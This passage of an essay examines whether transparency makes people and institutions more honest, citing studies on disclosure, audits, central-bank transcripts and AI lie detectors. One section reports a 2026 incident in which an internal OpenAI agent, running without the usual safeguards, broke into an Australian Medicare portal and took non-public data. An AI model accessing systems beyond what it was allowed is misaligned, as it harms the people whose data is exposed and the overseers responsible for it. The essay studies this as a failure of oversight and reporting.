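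Experts can respond to this pressure in several ways, which Nguyen illustrates with the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds artists. Members of Congress suspected it of favouritism and complained that the plays it supported did badly at the box office. Its staff might have kept choosing plays for their artistic merit but invented commercial reasons for the record, which Nguyen calls "Deception". They might have considered only plays likely to sell enough tickets and chosen the best of those ("Limitation"). Or they might have started choosing plays for their ticket sales ("Guidance").

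O'Neill's criticism applies only to invented reasons. Experts can easily get away with inventing reasons when they fill in their own paperwork, but this is much harder when overseers have independent evidence, such as ticket sales. Better checking can stop the lying and still lead to worse decisions. An official who has really come to care only about ticket sales is being honest when she says she chose a play because it would sell. Much of Nguyen's worry is therefore about the loss of expertise, and it is only partly about honesty.

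His examples show how this can happen with numbers that look sensible. Charity Navigator, which rates American charities for donors, long gave better scores to those that spent less on administration, so charities competed by cutting staff they needed. The US State Department judged other countries' efforts against sex trafficking largely by arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have looked like a failure because it had fewer traffickers to convict. After a magazine began to rank American law schools, administrators at first weighed the rankings against their other aims, but within a decade most seem to have made a high ranking their main goal.

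Nguyen chose these cases because they are stark, so they don't show how often transparency does more harm than good. He also says that transparency exposes corruption, bias and incompetence, and that we sometimes need a great deal of it. He thinks it is easiest to justify when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt and the people watching are careful and well-intentioned. Two changes can make transparency less intrusive. Experts can answer to other experts, as when one philosophy department marks samples of another's student essays, although this won't satisfy a legislator who distrusts all philosophers. Or the public can judge the results without examining the reasoning. That works for a bridge, but where only experts understand what a good result would be, outsiders may again choose the wrong measure.

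He makes an exception for experts whose knowledge doesn't cover their whole task. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Its developers had to decide whether to include poverty as a factor, which improves the predictions but may lead to harsher treatment of poor people. Since experts on machine learning are not experts on fairness, they have a weaker claim to make that choice without oversight.

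### Disclosure as a licence to exaggerate

Experiments can test whether openness has the effects both philosophers say it might have. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore studied the common practice of requiring advisers to disclose their conflicts of interest. Participants earned more for accurately estimating the value of coins in a series of jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Each participant had an adviser who could examine the jars closely.

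Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, and they suggested about $16 on average. Others earned more when the estimate was high. These advisers suggested about $20 when the estimator didn't know how they were paid, and about $24 when the experimenters told the estimator. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who didn't know.

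Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and because they feel it is acceptable to mislead someone who has been warned. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model of the job applicant, the employer could subtract a predictable exaggeration. The estimators with the coin jars could have made a similar correction, but they didn't discount the advice enough.

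The advisers had no reputation to protect, faced no penalty, and couldn't refuse the payment that created their conflict of interest. The ability to refuse matters. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. A disclosure rule may thus make some doctors refuse gifts from drug companies while making those who accept them less careful about their advice.

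### Performing for an audience

People who speak in public may also say what makes them look good. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Andrea Prat (2005) explained how this can happen even when the audience wants only good advice.

Suppose an official must recommend either raising interest rates or leaving them alone, and people generally think there is a 70% chance that leaving them alone is right. Half of officials are brilliant and always know the answer. The other half are good, and their analysis points to the right answer 80% of the time. A good official finds that the figures favour a rise. Taking the general expectation into account, he should believe there is a 63% chance that a rise is right, so his honest advice is to raise rates.

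If officials advise honestly, brilliant ones recommend a rise 30% of the time and good ones 38% of the time. Someone who hears only the recommendation will therefore think an official is 44% likely to be brilliant if he recommends a rise and 53% likely if he does not. So an official who believes a rise is right looks better if he hides that belief.

Now suppose that people judge him only after they learn which choice was right. They will put the chance that he is brilliant at 56% if his advice was right and zero if it was wrong. On average, he can expect them to put it at 35% if he honestly recommends a rise and 20% if he does not, so he does better by being honest. In this example, showing the public only the advice discourages honesty, but showing it the results as well encourages honesty.

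In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat looked for such effects in the committee that sets US interest rates. Its members had long believed that nobody kept a verbatim record of their meetings. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Hansen and colleagues took the 149 meetings that Alan Greenspan chaired and used software to sort members' statements into 40 topics. They then compared newer members with experienced ones, assuming that newer members had more need to build a reputation.

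After the change, newer members seem to have prepared more thoroughly. They cited more figures and covered more topics when they described the economy. But they also took less part in the back-and-forth over policy, which Hansen and colleagues read as a sign of conformity. On balance, what newer members said had more influence on later discussion, which suggests that better preparation outweighed the loss of debate. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had found in an earlier study, *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), that members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew about the transcripts.

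These studies measure what members talked about and how often they disagreed, but neither can show whether members said what they believed. A member who reads out a prepared statement may mean every word. But if members stopped voicing some disagreements, the record became a less complete guide to their opinions just as outsiders gained access to it.

An audience may also punish candour. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran, 2012) describes an experiment in Vietnam's National Assembly, where delegates can question ministers but the Communist Party controls who stands for election. An online newspaper published pages on 144 randomly chosen delegates, showing what each had asked in the assembly and how they compared with others. The pages made no difference on average, but in provinces where many people used the internet, delegates with a page asked fewer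 questions and were later less likely to be re-elected. Most likely, the party was watching and disliked what a more visible delegate might say.

### Visibility without consequences

Publishing a fact changes nothing if nobody reads it or if its readers have no power. In *Transparency Is Not Enough*, Catharina Lindstedt and Daniel Naurin (2010) compared corruption across roughly a hundred countries. They distinguish transparency, meaning that information is available, from publicity, meaning that it reaches people. They found that greater openness went with less corruption mainly in countries where people were well educated and could vote officials out in fair elections. A free press also seemed to do more against corruption than rules under which governments publish information about themselves.

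Comparisons between countries are weak evidence about causes, since countries with educated voters and fair elections differ from others in many ways. The measure of corruption also relies on people's perceptions. Still, the result is what we would expect from the earlier calculations about cheating, because a seller who will never lose a customer has no reason to care whether buyers can read about his broken bicycles.

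### Where exposure reduced theft

In the early 1990s, Uganda's government paid its primary schools a grant for each pupil through district offices. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson surveyed 250 schools and found that between 1991 and 1995 they had received only 13% of the money on average. Most had received nothing. The government then began publishing in newspapers how much it had sent to each district, and told schools to post what they received. When Reinikka and Svensson returned to the schools, they found that in 2001 more than 80% of the money was reaching them.

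*Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (2005) tries to isolate the effect of the newspapers by comparing schools near a newspaper outlet with schools further away. Head teachers near an outlet knew more about the rules and the timing of payments, and their schools gained more of their entitlement after the campaign began. A head teacher who read that the money had left the capital could go to the district office and ask for it.

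Paul Hubbard argues in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context* (2007) that the campaign has received too much credit. During the same years, Uganda made primary education free for most children and reformed its management of public money, and foreign donors began to watch it more closely. Any of these changes could have reduced theft without the newspaper campaign. Percentages can also exaggerate the improvement when a grant programme grows. If officials once stole 80 shillings of every 100 and later stole 60 of every 300, the share stolen would have fallen from 80% to 20%, but the amount stolen would have fallen by only a quarter. The comparison of schools by their distance from a newspaper outlet still suggests that information helped, though schools near an outlet may have had other advantages. It is uncertain how much of the improvement information explains.

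Brazil offers cleaner evidence because the federal government has used a lottery since 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) used records from 1,949 municipalities to compare those that had already been audited with those facing their first audit. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action against local officials about 20% more likely. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of legal penalties and relatively little to fear of losing votes.

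Voters do respond when they hear about corruption before an election. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, found that when the government published audit results before the vote, mayors whose audits revealed two violations became about 7 percentage points less likely to win re-election. The drop was about 11 points where a local radio station could spread the news.

An 8% reduction is modest for a programme that sends teams of auditors into town halls. Some of it may also reflect better hiding, since auditors can count only what they find. But the reduction bears on honesty as well as theft. Officials who steal public money usually have to forge invoices or rig tenders to conceal it, so less theft probably means fewer false documents.

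Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compared audits with public participation in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Engineers dug samples out of each road to estimate what it should have cost, and Olken compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. In some villages he raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%, and the share of spending that couldn't be accounted for fell by about 8 percentage points, from around 28%. In others he invited hundreds of villagers to meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. The invitations had little effect on average. They reduced missing wages, which villagers could check against their own pay, but not missing materials.

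The audits also led village project officials to give more jobs to their relatives, which bears on Nguyen's argument. Auditors were looking for missing money, and no money goes missing when an official hires a relative at the normal wage.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The table sets these cases side by side.

| Case | What became visible | Who could use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
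| Coin jars | How the adviser was paid | A listener who couldn't check the jar | More exaggerated advice |
| US Federal Reserve | What members said, five years later | Anyone judging their ability | More preparation, less debate |
| Vietnam | What delegates asked | Mainly the ruling party | Fewer questions where many people were online |
| Uganda | Sums sent to each district | Head teachers owed the money | More money arrived, for disputed reasons |
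| Indonesia, meetings | Officials' accounts of spending | Villagers | Little effect on average |
| Indonesia, audits | Spending records and the road itself | Government auditors | Less missing money |
| Brazil | Spending records | Auditors, courts and voters | Corruption fell by 8% |

In the cases where exposure reduced wrongdoing, someone could compare an official's claim with a fact that didn't depend on the official's word, such as whether the money had reached the school or the gravel was in the road. The estimators in the coin-jar experiment learned why their adviser might mislead them but still couldn't count the coins. Committee members and assembly delegates were expressing opinions, and no record can show whether a person holds the opinion she expresses.

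Readers also need a reason to check. Ugandan head teachers had lost money that belonged to their schools, and Indonesian villagers noticed when their own wages were short. Few people will spend an evening checking whether a road contains enough stone when the whole village would share the benefit. Paid auditors avoid this problem because checking is their job.

Penalties matter too, but they help only if the people who impose them want honest conduct. Vietnamese delegates had good reason to fear consequences, and fear seems to have made them quieter. Officials have a reason to avoid telling the truth when a system makes them visible to an audience that dislikes it.

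These few studies come from very different places, and other differences between them could explain some of the results. Still, the pattern suggests a way to reconcile the philosophers with the evidence. O'Neill's and Nguyen's strongest examples concern reasons, judgements and references, while the successful audits dealt with money. Officials may well become more honest when their accounts are opened and less honest when their deliberations are. Even this distinction is too simple if outsiders then treat some easily counted figure as the whole purpose of the work.

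### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

A 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows how much can depend on a company's willingness to report itself. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal that holds statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

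OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later. It took nine days from the email for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. The time between the breach and that point divides as follows:

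| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from the second day, staff at Services Australia |

A duty to report breaches promptly would mainly have shortened the 29-day delay. The longest delay arose because neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed the breach, and only better monitoring could have shortened it. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay.

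Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach in late September, and on 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he began with an apology. OpenAI acknowledged at the hearing that it should have told the people affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. By the time of the hearing, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

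Nothing at the hearing showed that OpenAI had lied. Waiting to report a breach would be dishonest in the sense used here only if the company meant its silence to mislead someone, and Kwon gave a different reason for the delay. He gave another in the Kenyan broadcaster KBC's report, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, saying that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical contacts. Both explanations may be true. Members of parliament could question him about them, the kind of active checking that O'Neill recommends, but they couldn't compare his answers with the company's internal messages.

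Disclosure let Services Australia investigate and repair the weakness. OpenAI promised to notify people even when its information was incomplete, and Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitored training in real time. KBC reported that OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about a further breach within 48 hours, though that figure is OpenAI's own and covers one incident. These improvements followed public embarrassment, so they are some evidence that exposure can change conduct.

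The first assurance on the question that mattered most to the public, whether the agent had accessed patients' records, still came from the company responsible. The email said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that it had. The government was not fully open either. In November it published 18 recommendations from its agencies' rapid review, but not the findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Emails and text messages later tabled in parliament showed that government staff had worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

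Publishing the recommendations alone let readers check how ministers described them. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies. But the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider" such a rule. The difference may not matter in the end, because the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to make reporting compulsory. Until then, companies decide whether to report, as both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament.

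Requiring companies to report breaches may not be enough on its own when only the company knows what happened. Suppose reporting a breach costs a company 1 in fines and bad publicity, and hiding it costs *F* if someone else finds out. If outsiders would discover one hidden breach in twenty, a company that cares only about these costs will report only if *F* is more than 20. If independent inspectors raised the chance to one in four, *F* would only need to be more than 4. The planned regulator would be able to penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models as well as for failing to report quickly. That seems sensible, because inspections make a reporting rule easier to enforce.

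### The case for mutual visibility

Defenders of transparency can accept most of this evidence and conclude that institutions have been open in the wrong way. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, makes the best-known argument of this kind in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He asks readers to imagine two cities with cameras on every street corner. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those inside the police station. Brin thinks cameras will spread regardless of the law, so people can choose only who gets to use them. He also thinks privacy rules tend to stop ordinary people from watching while the powerful continue to do so.

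Brin expects mutual visibility to encourage restraint as well as honesty. Restaurant diners could stare at the next table or lean over to listen, but they seldom do, because others would notice. He answers O'Neill's worry about floods of information by arguing that science, courts, markets and elections all give people a reason to look for their rivals' mistakes, so the public doesn't have to sort everything itself. Competitors, for example, have more reason than customers to expose a company that inflates its figures.

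The Vietnamese experiment doesn't count against this proposal, because voters could see the delegates, but neither the voters nor the delegates could see much of the party. Brin might also point to the British Post Office, which failed to disclose what it knew about the faults in Horizon. O'Neill is right that many secrets are harmless, but often only the people keeping a secret know whether it is harmless.

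The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in *The Myth of the 'Transparent Society'* (2008) that equal visibility doesn't give people equal power. If a police officer demands to see your identity card, you gain very little by seeing his, because only he has the power to arrest. On this view, citizens need rules that restrict what the powerful may see and do, as well as the ability to watch them. Mutual visibility also wouldn't solve Nguyen's problem. A surgeon who could watch her hospital's oversight board would learn how little its members knew about surgery, but they would still judge her work.

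The Medicare breach resembled Brin's first city. OpenAI's agent could access a government computer, while the government couldn't inspect OpenAI's training records. Opening those records would have made the relationship more equal, but someone would also have had to read them. According to Information Age, OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using its own AI models and around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. No parliamentary committee could do this by hand. Outsiders would need automated auditors, and anyone relying on them would have to know how well they work.

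## What experiments with AI lie detectors and automated auditors show

Whether an AI lie detector makes people lie less depends partly on how often it is right and what listeners do with its verdicts. Researchers have measured both factors in laboratory and online experiments, usually with statements that people made without any threat of detection. To find out whether people lie less when they know a machine may check them, researchers have to let them choose whether to lie.

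### How often the detectors are right

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, recruited 986 people online to describe something they really intended to do the next weekend. Each person then wrote a false statement about an activity they had no intention of carrying out, and earned £2 if a later participant believed it. After discarding careless answers, the researchers had 1,536 statements, half of them lies. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, on four-fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest, repeating this until it had classified every statement.

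The detector classified 66.9% of statements correctly. It caught 80.8% of the lies but also wrongly flagged 47.1% of the true statements. People who judged the statements without help were right 46.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

A newer model might do better than BERT, which dates from 2018. But a short text may not contain enough evidence, since a false sentence about visiting one's sister on Saturday can be identical to a true one. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that computer-based detectors have ranged in accuracy from 60% to 90% and generalise poorly from one kind of statement to another. A detector trained on weekend plans may therefore be little use for detecting lies in bicycle advertisements.

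Video contains more evidence than text. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) studied *Golden Balls*, a British game show that ended in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two contestants talked briefly about a prize, worth more than £13,000 on average, and then each secretly chose "split" or "steal". If both split, they shared the prize. If only one stole, that contestant took it all. If both stole, neither got anything. Contestants almost always said they would split, but 46% stole.

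The researchers trained an algorithm on 302 contestants, using their facial expressions, voices, words, age and sex, and the size of the prize. It correctly predicted 65.6% of the choices made by 128 other contestants. People who watched the videos were right 53.5% of the time, about as often as someone who always guessed "split".

Age was one of the most important features in the algorithm's predictions, because younger contestants stole more often. The algorithm could rate a 20-year-old's promise as less reliable than a 60-year-old's even if both spoke the same words in the same way. Using age may improve predictions about a group, but a person's age is a poor reason to accuse them of lying. The contestants appeared on television between 2007 and 2009, so they had no reason to hide the expressions that the algorithm would later use.

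### What an accusation is worth

Half of the statements in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues were lies. In most settings the share is probably much smaller, which makes an accusation less likely to be correct, as in the earlier example of the job applicants. The table applies the experiment's error rates to 1,000 statements.

| Share of statements that are lies | Lies flagged | True statements flagged | Share of flags that are right |
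|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 404 | 235 | 63% |
| 20% | 162 | 376 | 30% |
| 10% | 81 | 424 | 16% |
| 1% | 8 | 466 | 2% |

In every row, the detector flags 81% of lies and 47% of true statements, so a flag always multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by about 1.7. If lies and true statements are equally common, a flagged statement is more likely to be a lie than not. If one statement in ten is a lie, a flag raises the probability of a lie only from 10% to about 16%.

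In that case, someone who accepted all of the detector's verdicts would misjudge 44% of the statements, while someone who believed every statement would misjudge 10%. The detector would be slightly more useful for reassurance, because 96% of the statements it cleared would be true, compared with 90% of all statements.

If one statement in ten is a lie, a detector that caught the same share of lies would have to flag fewer than 9% of true statements for most of its flags to be right. Requiring stronger evidence for a flag would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more lies. The calculation assumes that error rates stay the same when lying becomes rarer, but they might change because the people who still lie may be unusually good at it.

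These numbers matter most when an organisation screens many people, few of whom are lying. Von Schenk and colleagues mention that Frontex, the European Union's border agency, has pilot-tested algorithms with asylum seekers. A detector for border interviews would have its own error rates but could have the same problem.

### Who listens to the detector

A fallible detector could still help people who combined its verdicts with their own judgement. To see what people do in practice, von Schenk and colleagues gave 2,040 participants, whom they called judges, one statement each and paid £0.50 for a correct verdict. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies and that accusing an author could cost that author a bonus. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of 510:

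- One group had no detector.
- One group always saw the detector's verdict.
- One group could buy the verdict for £0.05.
- One group could also ask to buy it, but those who asked learned that it was unavailable and got their money back. This group shows whether people who want a detector are readier to accuse others in the first place.

Each group judged 255 lies and 255 true statements. The published percentages give the following numbers of accusations:

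| Group | Accusations against liars | Accusations against honest authors | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| Verdict unavailable to those who asked | 55 | 63 | 48% |
| Verdict for sale | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| Verdict always shown | 94 | 61 | 56% |
| Detector alone | 206 | 120 | 67% |

Judges without a detector accused only 19% of authors, although they knew that half were lying. This fits truth-default theory, and also the simpler explanation that people dislike making accusations they can't support.

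Both groups that could see verdicts made more accusations, about 30% and 32%, but they differed in whom they accused. Judges who always saw the verdict made 54 more accusations against liars than judges who had no detector, and only 3 more against honest authors. Judges who could buy the verdict made 43 more accusations against liars than those with no detector, and 21 more against honest authors. Some of this contrast may be luck, because the gap between 51% and 56% correct verdicts could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Still, the results don't support the fear that a detector can only increase accusations without making them more accurate.

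About a third of the judges who could buy the detector's verdict did so, and nearly all of them followed it. These buyers accused 85% of the authors whose statements the detector had flagged and 6% of the others. Judges who saw the verdict without asking for it accused only 40% of the authors it flagged. Buyers don't seem to have been much more inclined to accuse people in general, because judges who asked for a verdict and couldn't get one accused 28% of authors, compared with 21% among those who didn't ask, a difference small enough to be chance.

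The researchers infer that judges who would not have bought the verdict ignored it when they saw it anyway. The accusation rates fit this explanation well. If 31% of judges had responded to a flag as the buyers did, and the rest had accused at the 20% rate of those who chose not to buy, 40% would have accused after a flag, which matches the observed rate.

People were more likely to buy the detector's verdict if they thought the detector was better than they were, or less prone to false accusations. This suggests that at least some buyers wanted to get the answer right. The chance to shift responsibility to a machine could also explain buyers' readiness to accuse, but people who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation were no more or less likely to buy the verdict.

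The judges' behaviour would also affect how well the detector could deter lying. In the earlier calculation about job applicants, deterrence depended on how much more often liars were penalised than honest people. For the detector alone, that gap is 34 percentage points, so a penalty of about three times the gain from lying would be enough. For judges who always saw its verdict, the gap is only 13 points, and the penalty would need to be nearly eight times the gain. Judges without a detector accused honest authors slightly more often than liars, so no penalty based on their accusations could deter lying.

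### When people overrule an accurate detector

A more accurate lie detector would help less if people hesitated to act on its accusations. Loconte and colleagues asked 373 participants to judge statements about experiences such as operations and car accidents. Half of the statements contained lies. Each statement came with a verdict on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "true"). Participants thought the verdicts came from an AI system, but the researchers had invented them, making them right 54% of the time for one group and 89% of the time for another. Participants then gave their own judgments on the same scale.

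When the system's verdict was "lie", participants' answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the verdict, but when it was "true", their answers were only 5 points closer to "lie". Participants disagreed most with the most confident accusations, although Loconte and colleagues had expected people to follow an accurate system more closely when it was more confident. The researchers think this may be because calling someone a liar has a social cost and because people overestimate their ability to spot lies.

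Arithmetic may explain part of the pattern. A participant who always answers +20 is 25 points from a hesitant accusation of −5 but 65 points from a confident one of −45. People who partly followed the verdict and partly leaned towards believing the speaker would show a weaker version of the same pattern, even if confident accusations didn't put them off. The researchers also assigned confidence levels at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. Participants who gave confidence little weight therefore lost no useful information, though they couldn't have known this.

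The experiment gives clearer evidence that people made an accurate system less effective. Given one true statement and one lie, the 89% system would score the true one higher about 90% of the time. Participants who saw its verdicts did so only 76% of the time. With the 54% system, participants did about as well as the system itself. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), in which accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule a detector that was 69% accurate.

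Many writers want a human to make the final decision in courts and similar settings. These experiments suggest that this protects some honest people but also lets many liars through. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, judges who always saw the detector's verdict wrongly accused half as many honest authors as the detector would have, but caught fewer than half as many liars.

### Timing and disclosure

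People can use an algorithm's prediction differently depending on when they see it. In a second experiment with *Golden Balls*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed participants 20 videos and told them that an algorithm had rated two of the contestants very likely to steal and two very unlikely to. Three of these four predictions were right. Some participants saw each prediction before the video, and others saw it afterwards.

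| | Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" contestants | Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" contestants | Correct predictions for "very likely" contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 37% | 44% | 41% |
| Flag after the video | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| Flag before the video | 27% | 65% | 61% |

A rational participant would reach the same conclusion in either order, because the information is the same. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think that people who see the flag first look for evidence that supports it, while people who have already formed an opinion give the flag less weight. They conclude that websites should flag deceptive videos as early as possible. But one flag in four was wrong in this experiment, and showing flags early would presumably make the wrong ones more persuasive too.

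People also need to know how good a detector is. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. OpenAI's GPT-4 had picked the right contestant in 56% of the transcripts. The researchers selected from its right and wrong guesses to create three advisers that were correct in one, two or three transcripts out of five. The 545 participants made their own guesses, saw an adviser's guesses, and could then switch.

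Participants who didn't know the adviser's accuracy switched in 22% to 25% of cases, whichever adviser they had. On average they expected it to be right about three times in five. The best adviser was that accurate, and it raised participants' accuracy from around 37% to 48%. But the worst adviser lowered their accuracy from about 31% to 26%. When participants learned that the worst adviser was right only one time in five, they switched less often and no longer lost accuracy. Disclosing the best adviser's accuracy made little difference, because it was close to what participants already expected.

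The worst adviser was an extreme case, since it did worse than random guessing. But someone could use a poor detector to spread lies, as Bhattacharya and colleagues warn, and a good one may perform badly on unfamiliar kinds of statements. A single accuracy figure can also mislead. An employer who read that the detector for weekend plans was "67% accurate" might assume that two-thirds of its accusations were right, when the true figure could be 16%. Employers would need to know a detector's separate error rates for liars and honest people, measured on statements like the ones they want to judge.

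### Whether speakers lie less

None of these experiments measured whether detectors make speakers more honest. The writers in the weekend experiment lied because the researchers told them to, and both game shows took place long before the researchers built their detectors. In *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (Protte and Djawadi, 2025), people chose whether to lie while they faced a possible check.

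The experiment worked as follows:

1. Each of 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany privately drew a card with a number from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer.
2. In each session, one participant chosen at random won a prize of €15 times the number they had reported.
3. An auditor drew a number from 1 to 10 and checked the winner's card if the draw was no higher than the report. Larger claims were therefore more likely to lead to a check.
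4. If the card didn't match the report, the auditor drew another number, from 1 up to the reported number. If this draw was no higher than the number on the card, the winner kept the full prize. Otherwise, the winner received only €7.50 times the number on the card.

The participants didn't know that 95 of the 100 cards in the urn carried a 2. After each session the researchers counted the remaining cards. They found that one participant had drawn a 1 and reported it honestly, and everyone else had drawn a 2, so anyone who reported more than 2 had lied.

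For a participant who drew a 2 and reported *r*, the chance of a check was *r*/10, and the chance that a check led to a penalty was (*r* − 2)/*r*. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of (*r* − 2)/10. The winner's prospects were then:

| Report | Chance of a penalty | Prize without a penalty | Average prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 0% | €30 | €30 |
| 3 | 10% | €45 | €42 |
| 4 | 20% | €60 | €51 |
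| 5 | 30% | €75 | €57 |
| 6 | 40% | €90 | €60 |

The biggest lie was the riskiest but paid the most on average, so these audits could deter only people who disliked risk or felt uncomfortable about lying.

In some sessions the auditor was a member of the research team who drew numbered balls from an urn. In others it was a computer program that followed the same rules. Some participants knew the full rules. The rest knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize.

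| Auditor and rules | Participants | Honest | Lied, but not to the maximum | Reported a 6 | Average exaggeration among liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, known rules | 48 | 52% | 35% | 13% | 2.3 |
| Machine, known rules | 41 | 51% | 39% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Human, undisclosed rules | 43 | 60% | 19% | 21% | 3.1 |
| Machine, undisclosed rules | 38 | 42% | 11% | 47% | 3.7 |

When participants knew the rules, they behaved much the same with a human auditor as with a machine. When they didn't know the rules, those who lied to the machine told bigger lies. This result also holds if honest participants are counted as exaggerating by zero. More people lied to the machine with undisclosed rules than in the other groups, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

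Protte and Djawadi suggest that people who know the rules can work out how risky each lie is, and may settle for a modest one. To people who don't know the rules, a small lie may seem as risky as a large one, so anyone who lies might as well claim the maximum. This would explain why lies grew under both auditors, but not why they were biggest with the machine. That may be because people care what a human auditor thinks of them. It can't be because they believe machines make more mistakes, since most participants thought humans made more.

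The comparison between the human and the machine under undisclosed rules included only 17 liars in one group and 22 in the other, and its *p*-value of 0.044 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also didn't preregister their hypotheses. The evidence that hiding the machine's rules led to bigger lies is stronger, because that difference was much larger.

Every group faced an auditor, so the experiment can't show how much people would have lied without one. In total, 48% of participants lied. Protte and Djawadi cite a review of similar experiments in which about half of participants cheated, and they note that most such experiments involve no penalties. Comparisons between different studies are unreliable, but the similar rates give no sign that the audits deterred many people, perhaps because lying still paid so well.

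### Auditors and lie detectors

The machine in Paderborn revealed the truth by checking the card, much as a tax office compares a return with bank records. A lie detector has to infer dishonesty from someone's words or face, and a person can defeat it by changing the words. Protte and Djawadi mention research by Cao and colleagues (2023) on companies that adjust the tone and structure of their reports to suit the software that reads them. Similarly, a seller who learned which phrases tended to set off a detector could avoid them and still lie about the brakes.

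This complicates Protte and Djawadi's advice to organisations to make the rules of automated checks clear or, where the rules are hard to understand, to consider returning the work to people. A tax office can safely announce that larger claims are more likely to be checked, and how large the penalties are. The two groups in Paderborn that knew the rules had this kind of information. Publishing the cues that a lie detector uses would help honest people challenge false accusations, but it would also show liars what to avoid. Checks against independent records mostly avoid this problem, because knowing that an auditor will look at the card doesn't change the number on it.

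### A field experiment

Researchers could use a marketplace for second-hand bicycles to test whether a lie detector makes sellers more honest or mainly leads to more accusations. They would need to know which faults the sellers knew about. They could recruit sellers whose bicycles had recently been to a repair shop and, with the sellers' permission, get the shop's written list of faults. If a seller had received a list that included faulty brakes and then advertised the brakes as perfect, that would be much better evidence of dishonesty than a faulty bicycle alone.

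The researchers could then assign cities at random to four versions of the marketplace:

| | Buyers don't see verdicts | Buyers see verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers don't know about the detector | Ordinary marketplace | Shows how verdicts affect buyers |
| Sellers know about the detector | Shows how the warning affects sellers | Shows both effects together |

Assigning whole cities to groups would make it harder for sellers in one group to hear about the detector from sellers in another. The version in which only buyers know about the verdicts would still be hard to keep secret for long, and an ethics committee might reject it.

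If sellers who knew about the detector concealed fewer faults, the detector would have made them more honest. If they concealed just as many and buyers rejected honest sellers more often, it would mainly have increased accusations. It could also do both, and the researchers would then have to weigh the faults buyers learned about against the sales honest sellers lost. They would also need to count vague advertisements, since a seller might replace "perfect brakes" with "rides well" and still mention no fault.

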